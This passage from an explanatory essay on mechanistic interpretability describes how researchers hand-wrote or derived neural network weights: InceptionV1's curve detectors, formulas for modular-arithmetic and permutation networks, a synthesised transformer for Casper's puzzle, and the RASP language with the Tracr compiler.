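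The plain circuit also gives equal attention to every earlier successor of the current token, and in real text words like "the" or "New" have many different successors. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads that adapt their attention in such cases. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Either the experiment did not identify all of its induction heads, or other parts of the model can do some of the same work.

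## Rebuilding the curve detectors of an image classifier

The rule behind an induction head is simple enough to write down without studying a trained network, but detecting curves in photographs is harder, and in 2020 classical computer vision had arguably still not solved it. InceptionV1 contains neurons that detect curves, although it was trained only to sort photographs into categories. To write such neurons by hand, researchers at OpenAI first had to learn the method from the network's weights. They expected to understand the ten neurons in a week and spent months on them. *Curve Circuits*, which Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in January 2021, describes the method and the network they wrote with it.

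### What the neurons respond to

The ten neurons are in InceptionV1's fifth layer, and each responds to curves of a different orientation. Layers three, four and six also contain curve-detecting neurons, but those in layer five have the cleanest responses. The team measured these responses in detail and could then compare the hand-written version with the original.

The most laborious work was on a single neuron, 3b:379, which fires on only about 11% of image patches, and usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by eye without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on them. Patches where it fired strongly reliably contained a curve in its preferred orientation. Patches where it fired weakly tended to contain flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. The neuron's activation before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, was lowest for curves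 more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation.

The neuron rarely fires strongly, so the researchers checked how much curves contribute to its output by weighting each activation level by how often it occurs. By this measure, which they considered conservative, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some patches that Cammarata had marked as curveless did contain faint curves. A hand-written version that responds only to clear curves would leave out this remainder, whatever its cause.

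Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of their curves, so the team also drew curves and varied both. The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. On a map with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other, each neuron's responses fill a triangle. A tight curve runs through many more directions than a nearly straight one, so the neuron responds to it over a much wider range of rotations. The triangles also contain thin wisps, where a barely visible change in the drawing moves the response by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the detectors are fragile. Tidy hand-written weights might well lack these wisps, and would then detect curves better but imitate the original neurons less closely.

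The team used drawings of corners to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. Corners excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response was strongest when the corner came closest to the preferred curve. The response grew as the team rounded the corners off.

Finally, they plotted the responses of the whole family around a circle of orientations. Each neuron's response is bell-shaped, and together the neurons cover most of the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers pointed out that other neurons in the layer, which they called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

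### The algorithm in the weights

The team already knew what most of the neurons involved represented. Olah estimated in his slides that the team had covered about 80% of InceptionV1's early layers.

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe of a particular orientation at a particular place. The second layer contains more Gabor-like filters. The network combines these filters into rudimentary line detectors and then proper ones, which are present by the third layer. Line detectors feed early curve detectors in the fourth layer, and the full curve detectors in the fifth layer combine lines with early curves.

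The weights at each later step follow much the same plan. Any short piece of a curve is nearly a straight line along the curve's tangent. An arch, for example, rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right, so a neuron can detect one if it has positive weights from rising-line detectors on the left of its patch, level-line detectors at the top and falling-line detectors on the right.

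For the last step, Olah and colleagues show the five-by-five grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector better matches the curve. If the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative all along the curve.

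The negative weights can remove a fault in the early detectors. Curve neurons in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which the researchers called echoes, and the ten neurons in the fifth layer don't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early detector gives 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. Suppose also that the later neuron has a weight of 1 from the early detector of its own orientation and a weight of −0.5 from the opposite one. Its totals for the right curve and for the opposite curve are

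$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85, \qquad 0.3 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.2$$

The neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so the echo disappears. Removing it this way reduces the response to the right curve by 15%. Without the negative weight, the echo would pass through at 0.3.

These grids slightly simplify the network. In this part of InceptionV1, a layer first compresses its input into fewer channels and then applies the five-by-five weights to those channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one readable grid per pair of neurons, ignoring the cut-off at zero between the two steps. Someone writing weights for the original architecture would have to split each grid back into two stages.

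### What symmetry saves

The weights rotate along with the orientation of the detector. If $W_{\phi,\theta}(p)$ is the weight that a curve detector of orientation θ has for an early detector of orientation φ at grid position *p*, and $R_\alpha$ is a rotation by the angle α about the centre of the grid, then approximately

$$W_{\phi+\alpha,\;\theta+\alpha}(R_\alpha\, p) = W_{\phi,\theta}(p)$$

Olah and colleagues call circuits with this property equivariant, meaning that the weights for one detector determine the weights for all the others. With ten orientations in each layer, there are 100 grids of 25 weights between the two families, or 2,500 numbers. A person who relies on the symmetry works out only the ten grids that lead into one detector, or 250 numbers, and a loop in the program rotates them to the other nine orientations. The symmetry reduces the work in the same way at every step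 where one rotated family is used to build another.

In his 2021 text for Open Philanthropy, Olah mentions scale and hue as well as rotation, and estimates that equivariance can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. If the whole curve circuit, with its roughly 50,000 parameters, were simplified that much, about 1,000 numbers would be left to explain. Most of those would follow from the tangent rule.

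The symmetry is only approximate, though. Ten evenly spaced detectors would sit 36 degrees apart, and a five-by-five grid of weights can be rotated exactly by a quarter turn but not by 36 degrees. A program therefore has to redraw the curve for each orientation and read the weights off the new drawing. InceptionV1's ten detectors are also unevenly spaced, as the gaps in their coverage show. A program that spaced them evenly would produce a more regular family than training did, which would account for part of any mismatch between the two.

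### The hand-written network

According to the credits of *Curve Circuits*, Olah first understood how lines and edges make up the curve neurons, and Cammarata worked out the details. Olah also made the first version of the artificial network, which Cammarata expanded for the article. A Python program set the weights in all five layers, from the edge filters up to the curve detectors.

Olah set the weights using his rules, without looking at the original network, so their match with InceptionV1 isn't a result of copying. But he had been trying since 2018 to explain neurons by their weights and knew roughly what a good answer looked like, so the match doesn't show that someone who had read only a description of the circuit could have produced these weights.

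To compare the hand-written detectors with InceptionV1's own, the researchers again showed drawn curves of varying radius and orientation to both and mapped the responses side by side. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written detectors approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Such maps would show whether a detector with the right preferred orientation tolerated too little rotation, responded to the opposite curve, or worked at only one radius, but they vary only two properties of the drawing.

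The hand-written network did worse on photographs, which vary in many more ways. Unlike the original, it was not robust to changes in colour and texture. InceptionV1's curve neurons respond in much the same way whether a curve is bright or dark, smooth or furry, red or green. Cammarata went through the families of neurons in the early layers and found that shape detectors take input from increasingly sophisticated texture neurons, and also from what the article calls cosmetic ones. The original's tolerance probably depends at least partly on these connections. InceptionV1's curve neurons also respond a little more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours.

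Another quirk worth trying to reproduce is what the researchers call combing. The curve neurons respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. The team considered several explanations and had no clear favourite. One was that many curves in the modern world have such lines. Another was that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors, since edge detectors in the second layer receive negative weights from perpendicular lines in the first. A hand-written network is well suited to testing the second explanation, because its author can leave out those connections and check whether the combing goes away.

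### The small weights and the missing replacement figure

Even in the original network, the explanation does not cover everything. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a long tail of smaller connections from other features to the curve detectors, and said they didn't understand the role of many of them. They saw no sign in these weights that the detectors also fire for anything other than curves. The weights could be noise left over from training, or they could add up to a noticeable effect if many of them push the same way. The rewrite matches the original on drawn curves without reproducing each of these weights, which is some evidence that they matter little there. This doesn't show that they are unimportant on photographs, where the rewrite falls short in colour and texture.

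A drop-in test would replace the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 with hand-written ones and measure how many photographs the network still classifies correctly, compared with the intact network and with one that has no curve detectors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that you can take a network whose weights are all zero, write in the weights by hand and even splice the result into the earlier network to replace the part you understood. He gave no figure for how well the spliced network performs, and it is unclear whether he was describing a working experiment or only a possibility in principle. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because a colour-blind replacement would pass different values to the next layer whenever a curve has a strong colour contrast or a rough texture.

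*Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, still includes the questions of how well one can hand-code curve detectors, whether the hand-coded version can include colour, and how much of the network's performance it recovers. It also suggests trying other early neurons. One candidate is the family of high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, and help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Olah and colleagues believed that all seven of their arguments, including the hand-written circuit, would work for these neurons with some adjustment. These detectors also come in rotated families, so the same saving applies.

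A second way to extend the work is to rebuild curve detectors in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in three image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet) and in models trained on images of places instead of objects. They conceded that they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features and circuits form across models. If the tangent rule does describe a method that different networks learn, a program that implements it should need only a few changes to match each of them, whereas weights copied from InceptionV1 would not help with the others.

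### Curve detectors that single neurons don't show

The 2021 rewrite has one neuron for each curve detector, but some of the curve features that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders have no neuron of their own. For the fifth layer, the autoencoder covered only the branch with five-by-five weights, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated. It represented that branch's activity using eight times as many directions as the branch has neurons. When Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test on the resulting features, some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at orientations between those the known neurons detect.

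One of the double curve detectors is mostly a mixture of three features. Two of them each respond to a single curve. The third responds to both curves, like the neuron, and Gorton suspected that it was a failure of the autoencoder. To test this, she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the third feature's strongest response shrank and those of the other two grew. This supports the view that the neuron holds two unrelated curve detectors in superposition, which would also explain how the network covers some of the missing orientations. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey.

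A new hand-written version could reproduce the behaviour of the full set of features on drawn curves by giving each missing orientation its own neuron. To replace the original layer, however, it would have to write its results in the same combinations of neurons. The person writing it would have to take those combinations from the trained network, since nothing about curves determines them.

Gorton also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a popular software library for this kind of research, differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. She corrected this before training her autoencoders. Anyone who compared new hand-written curve detectors with the uncorrected copy would be using a different network from the one Cammarata and Olah studied.

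## Writing the weights of modular-arithmetic networks as formulas

The curve detectors were hard to rewrite partly because nobody can say exactly what counts as a curve in a photograph, whereas arithmetic is exactly defined. Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face *p* is 12, so a nine-hour shift that starts at 10 ends at 7.

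Small networks trained on this task became the best-understood case in the field because theories about them are easy to check and their weights tend to end up orderly. With *p* = 113 there are only 12,769 possible questions, each with a known right answer, so a researcher can check a theory on all of them. The networks typically learn by grokking, which means that they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to correctly answer questions they haven't seen. By then, most of their weights follow regular waves that a formula can describe.

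### Adding by rotation

Place the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 at equal distances around a circle. The number *n* sits at the angle 2π*kn*/*p*, where the frequency *k* is the number of times one goes round the circle while counting up to *p*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same place. To score a possible answer *c*, turn back by the angle of *c* and take the cosine of the angle that is left. The cosine is 1 if nothing is left and smaller otherwise. With several frequencies, the score is a sum:

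$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

For *p* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the sum is 7 and the right answer is 2.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Score with *k* = 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but for large *p* the margin is tiny. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the margin.

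A network can get most of this from lookup tables. Its first weights can store the cosine and sine of each input's angle, and its last weights the cosine and sine of each answer's angle. The difficult step is in the middle. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the angle of the sum follows from

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and this requires multiplying something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. Neurons add their inputs, so the multiplication has to come from somewhere else.

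### Gromov's closed-form weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got the multiplication from neurons that square their total instead of setting negative totals to zero. Squaring *u* + *v* produces the product 2*uv* along with *u*² and *v*². His network has one layer of such neurons between input and output, and he wrote down a formula for every weight in it. Neuron *k* has one weight for each value *n* of the first number, one for each value *m* of the second and one for each answer *q*:

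$$u_k(n) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n + \varphi_k\right),\quad v_k(m) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m + \psi_k\right),\quad w_k(q) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q + \varphi_k + \psi_k\right)$$

The phases φ and ψ, which shift the waves sideways, are random numbers. The only constraint is that the phase of the output weights equals the sum of the two input phases.

To see why this works, expand the square. The product term 2*uv* equals

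$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m) + \varphi_k+\psi_k\right) + \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n-m) + \varphi_k-\psi_k\right)$$

Multiplying the left-hand cosine by the output weight gives a sum of terms, one of which is half of cos(2π*k*(*n* + *m* − *q*)/*p*). The method uses this term because it contains no phases and has the same sign in every neuron when *q* is the right answer. The other terms each contain a random phase, so they largely cancel over many neurons. With 100 neurons, the useful terms add up to about 50 for the right answer, while the others shift each answer's score by about 10 in a random direction. With 400 neurons, the figures are about 200 and 20. The formula is therefore approximate, and its accuracy rises with the network's width until it reaches 100%.

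A short script can write this network. For *p* = 97 and 200 neurons it has 58,200 weights, all of which follow from 400 random phases. The weights differ from run to run, so they can't be compared with trained weights number by number. But the formula predicts that each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Gromov trained networks of the same design and found that the successful ones had periodic weights, and that the difference between the output phase and the sum of the input phases clustered strongly around zero. The cluster was tighter with AdamW, a widely used training method, than with plain gradient descent. This comes close to Olah's wish for a theory that predicts parameters, because nothing in the task forces the three phases in a neuron to add up.

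The trained networks had noisier weights than the formula gives, though more data and longer training reduced the noise. They also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases.

A later theorem helps explain why training arrives at these weights. As *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it, Morwani and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network with squaring neurons is wide enough and has the largest possible margin, its weights must be cosines that satisfy Gromov's phase condition, and it must use every frequency. The margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over the best wrong one. The theorem describes the optimum but doesn't guarantee that a training run reaches it.

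The same formula covers more tasks with small changes. For *n*² + *m*², the squares of *n* and *m* replace *n* and *m* inside the cosines. For (*n* + *m*)², the input weights stay the same and the output weights use the square root of *q*. Most squares have two roots in modular arithmetic and the formula can use only one, so its accuracy on this task is about 51%. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers and reports that trained networks learn qualitatively similar weights.

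Gromov's networks learned multiplication, but he found no formula for their weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to how researchers had analysed these networks. They had broken the weights down into the waves that suit addition, which made the weights seem to use every frequency. Multiplication becomes addition when each nonzero number is written as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which leaves the remainder 2. In terms of these exponents, the trained transformer's weights are sparse again, and it adds the exponents much as before. Zero is not a power of the fixed number, so a hand-written version would have to treat it separately.

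### Replacing parts of a trained transformer with formulas

Gromov chose a design that made the mathematics easy. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a more standard network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of all pairs for *p* = 113. It used only five frequencies significantly: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each counts equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, so five frequencies are enough to separate them clearly.

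The attention heads do part of the multiplication in this network. A head's attention weight on the first number depends on both numbers and multiplies what the head copies. Two of the heads approximately compute products of sines and cosines this way. The other two mostly amplify the input signal.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network's computation with formulas and measured the loss on pairs left out of training. Loss is low when the network gives the right answers high probability.

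| Part of the computation | Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons | For each neuron, a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Outputs of the neuron layer | Only their components along cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Final scores of all answers | A weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

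The sum of cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using it in place of the scores cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value. This suggests that the other 5% is mostly noise that slightly hurts the network. But even the original loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer, so the improvement doesn't change any answers. The network's last weights use ten directions in the neuron outputs, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. In the reverse experiment, Nanda and colleagues removed these ten directions, and the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

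This is strong evidence that the transformer adds by rotation, but it falls short of writing the transformer's weights. The formulas describe the outputs of neurons and of the whole network, and 79 neurons had no formula. Nanda and colleagues also took the five frequencies from the trained network and fitted the coefficients to its outputs, which does not meet the clean-room condition. Some of this is unavoidable, because there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 available frequencies, and nothing in the task favors the five that this network learned.

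### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks do not all add in this way. They trained transformers with *p* = 59 and compared an ordinary one with one whose attention was constant, so that it always read equally from both numbers. Both arranged the numbers in circles and reached 100% accuracy. They called the rotation method the clock. The network with constant attention, which can't use attention to multiply, had learned a different method, which they named the pizza.

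The pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so it lies on a line at half the angle of the sum. The network only has to double that angle, and it can do this without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2*t*. Two ordinary neurons compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones. The resulting score for an answer is

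$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

In the example with *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, the factor for 3 + 4 is 0.809, so the right answer scores 0.809 and its neighbours 0.25. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the factor is 0.309, so the scores are 0.309 and 0.095. The clock formula gives 1 and 0.309 for both sums. The two methods therefore give the same answers but differ in how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, and Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by the scores. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

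The pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction gives little information about the sum. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. The network also had three more circles that work best for the pairs on which the main three fail, and with all six it was always right. Handwritten pizza weights would need a similar set of circles, whereas the ordinary transformer was fully accurate with three.

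The details of a network's design affect which method it learns. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, networks switched from the pizza to the clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work. The best-understood formula in the field could therefore well be the wrong one for a randomly chosen network that adds perfectly.

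*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. If this is right, one explanation covers both kinds of network, but researchers still need the more detailed account of each kind to write its weights.

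### Three explanations of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is a group operation, a reversible rule for combining two things into a third. Another group operation is rearranging five objects and then rearranging them again. There are 120 such rearrangements, or permutations, and so 14,400 pairs to combine. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this task and proposed that the networks use a generalised form of the clock. In their account, a network turns each permutation into a grid of numbers (a matrix), multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer by how well it matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are the rotations of the clock.

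In their main network, two such matchings accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One essentially counts how many objects the answer sends to the right place. The other checks whether the answer and the true product both consist of an even number of swaps or both of an odd number. Replacing the network's scores with these two matchings alone cut the loss by 70%. The theory therefore met the standards of Nanda and colleagues.

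Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that rule out answers, and no matrix multiplication. For example, a neuron might add two numbers, one set by which object the later permutation moves to place 1 and the other by where the earlier permutation moves object 5. The numbers, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on one side and their negatives on the other, cancel exactly when the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. If the total is not zero, the neuron or a partner with opposite signs fires, which rules out every answer that moves object 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation. Stander and colleagues were uneasy that two teams could read the same network so differently, and concluded that it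 is very hard to be confident about such interpretations even in a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left open how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left too much freedom in the choice of weights. The new account supplies formulas for all of these weights. In the simplest case, it comes down to five numbers $s_1,\dots,s_5$ and one neuron for each place *i* and object *j*. If *y* is the earlier permutation and *x* the later one, the neuron computes the larger of 0 and $s_{x^{-1}(i)} - s_{y(j)}$, where $x^{-1}(i)$ is the position that *x* moves to *i*. The output weights then subtract the result from the score of every answer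 that moves *j* to *i*. Up to a constant that is the same for all answers, an answer *z* scores

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{5} \max\!\left(0,\; s_{x^{-1}(z(j))} - s_{y(j)}\right)$$

For the right answer, *x* moves *y*(*j*) to *z*(*j*), so both subscripts are the same, every term is 0 and the score is 0. If the five numbers are all different, any wrong answer pairs some larger number with a smaller one and scores below 0. With 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the closest wrong answers score −1. Someone could write these 25 neurons by hand in a few minutes.

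To check the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a trained network and a label for each neuron's role, and builds an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly. The program calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and the most the trained network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is bigger than the possible difference, the trained network must be right. Of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the program could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45. The same approach guaranteed nothing for any network when based on the account of Stander and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues concede that they may have translated that account too pessimistically.

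The new account also gave no guarantee for about half the networks. Many of these differed from the formulas. In some, for example, the numbers that should have been the same across a group of neurons were not. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks. They also repeated the ablation-style experiments that Stander and colleagues had used to support their theory, on a network for which that theory can't be true, and got results that also seemed to support it. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses the task, following the set-up of Stander and colleagues and adding other rules, such as combining *a*, *b* and the inverse of *a*.

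### A transformer rebuilt for a puzzle

In all of these cases, researchers knew the task and had to explain the weights. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper set a puzzle in which he kept the task secret. He labelled every point of a 113 by 113 grid 0 or 1 according to a rule, trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on about half of the points, and challenged others to work out what the network had learned. The rule combines three inequalities in the coordinates *x* and *y* with a remainder modulo 8 that depends only on *x*, so the label along each row is either constant or changes once or twice, but neighbouring rows can look quite different. The trained network labelled most points correctly, and its mistakes were concentrated near the curved boundaries between the two labels.

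In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) describes a weekend hackathon in which he wrote a program to set a transformer's weights. He based it on a suspicion he had formed while studying Casper's network, that the network stores the values of *y* at which the label changes in each row and compares *y* with them. In row 40, for example, the label is 0 through *y* = 64 and 1 after that, so the program stores 64.5 for that row, and a neuron fires if *y* − 64.5 is positive.

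His transformer has a residual stream of 30 dimensions, compared with 128 in Casper's network. One dimension holds *y*, 26 hold the information the network uses about *x*, and three mark positions. One attention head copies the information about *x* to the position where the network produces its output, and another does the same for *y*. He found suitable attention weights by trial and error. Each of 26 neurons then pushes the output toward 0 or 1. The finished network labeled all 12,769 points correctly.

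Goldstein had to make one change to the hypothesis before this worked. He had planned to give all votes equal weight, but in rows with two colour changes the votes for the middle stretch outweighed those for the ends. He therefore gave votes that apply all the way to the edge of the grid a hundred times the weight of votes that apply only up to another colour change.

Goldstein's network doesn't show that Casper's works the same way. Goldstein computed the stored change points from the secret rule, which was public by then, not from the trained weights. His network labels every point correctly, while Casper's makes mistakes, so the two must differ near the boundaries. He did not report how often they agree or put any of his parts into Casper's network.

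He did make two smaller comparisons. In the first, he trained a linear classifier to predict each network's output from the residual stream after the attention layer. It was right 85.2% of the time for Casper's network and 75.5% for his own, which made him less confident that the two store information in the same way. When he changed his network so that the attention heads did some of the subtraction, the figure rose to 84.0%, but he remained unsure whether Casper's network does this. He also tested the classifiers on the same points he had trained them on. In the second comparison, he added random noise to the stored values of *y* to see whether his network would then make the same kinds of mistakes as Casper's. Many of the new errors fell near the boundaries, but one region looked different, and he called the comparison unscientific.

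## Compiling programs into transformer weights with RASP and Tracr

Goldstein found his attention weights by trial and error, and Vogel had to keep track of what each coordinate of her network held. Software can do this work once someone has chosen an algorithm. The person writes the algorithm as a short program, and a compiler turns it into weights, much as an ordinary compiler turns source code into machine instructions. The person still needs a theory of what the network should compute, but no longer has to choose any numbers.

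### RASP, a language limited to what transformers can do

An ordinary programming language would not work for this, because most programs contain steps that no part of a transformer can perform. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a language without such steps, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). They cite Feynman's sentence about creating and understanding when they introduce a RASP program for simple logical inference. Others had trained transformers to do this task without finding out how the transformers did it.

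Every value in RASP is a sequence with one entry per token of the input. The program starts with two of them, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. It builds new sequences out of these with a few operations:

- Elementwise operations compute each entry from entries at the same position. For example, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. They correspond to the neuron layers, which process each position separately.
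- `select` compares two sequences and returns a grid of yes and no, called a selector, which records for each position which positions it reads from. It corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence, and gives each position the average of the entries it reads. If the first of three positions reads only itself, the second reads the first two and the third reads all three, then 10, 20, 30 becomes 10, 15, 20. A position that reads nothing gets a default value, normally 0.

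Vogel's network for "aabaab" fits into a short RASP program, with a `select`, an `aggregate` and a few elementwise steps.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position reads from another can depend only on those two positions, as in an attention head. Because of these limits, one can work out from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues did not go on to compile programs into actual weights.

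"Thinking Like Transformers" also tested whether RASP programs predict the size of network needed to learn a task. For each of eight tasks, four transformers were trained at the size the program called for. The best of the four usually reached more than 99.5% accuracy, and 96% on the hardest task, listing the tokens in order of frequency. Removing one layer lowered the average accuracy on reversing a sequence from 99.9% to 23.1%, but on sorting only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The sorting program needs two layers, but the one-layer transformers seemed to count how often each possible token occurred and work out the sorted sequence from the counts, which works if there are few possible tokens.

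In the network trained to reverse sequences, one head matched the program's selector exactly. Another, which helps compute the sequence's length, attended mostly to the last token, whereas the program reads evenly from all of them. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to follow three of their programs closely by adding a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. Those networks kept their accuracy above 99%, so the programs describe something a transformer can learn.

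### From three lines of code to a network

Two years later, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, published a compiler that goes all the way to the weights. Their main example is a program that computes, for each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. The selector `prevs` makes each position read from itself and everything before it, so the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Weiss and colleagues use the same computation to check whether brackets are balanced. The fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones must never go below zero, and must be zero at the end.

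Tracr first turns the program into a graph, in which `tokens` leads to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` lead to `frac_prevs`. It can then work out which values each sequence can contain, because the person compiling the program fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. With only the tokens x and y and three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr finds these values with simple rules that sometimes include a value that never occurs, but never miss one that does.

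The compiler needs these lists to lay out the residual stream, where it can store a sequence in two ways. A categorical encoding has one coordinate for each possible value, as in Vogel's layout. A numerical encoding has a single coordinate, set to the value itself. The programmer chooses between them, but the operations restrict the choice. Tracr's attention heads can compare only categorical values, so `tokens` and `indices` are categorical. Averaging makes sense only for numbers, so `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical. A head can copy a categorical value only if it never reads from more than one position.

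Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become neuron layers. The layer for `is_x` is a small lookup table that writes 1 to the `is_x` coordinate wherever the coordinate for the token x is 1. A function of two categorical sequences needs a neuron for each pair of values. For numerical inputs, the neurons divide the range into steps around the values on the list and assign an output to each step. A `select` and its `aggregate` together become an attention head, whose QK matrix comes from the selector and whose OV matrix comes from the averaging.

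The compiler builds these blocks in an intermediate language called Craft, where every coordinate has a name, such as `tokens:x` or `is_x`. This lets one block write to a coordinate and another read from it without anyone having to work out which matrix row it corresponds to.

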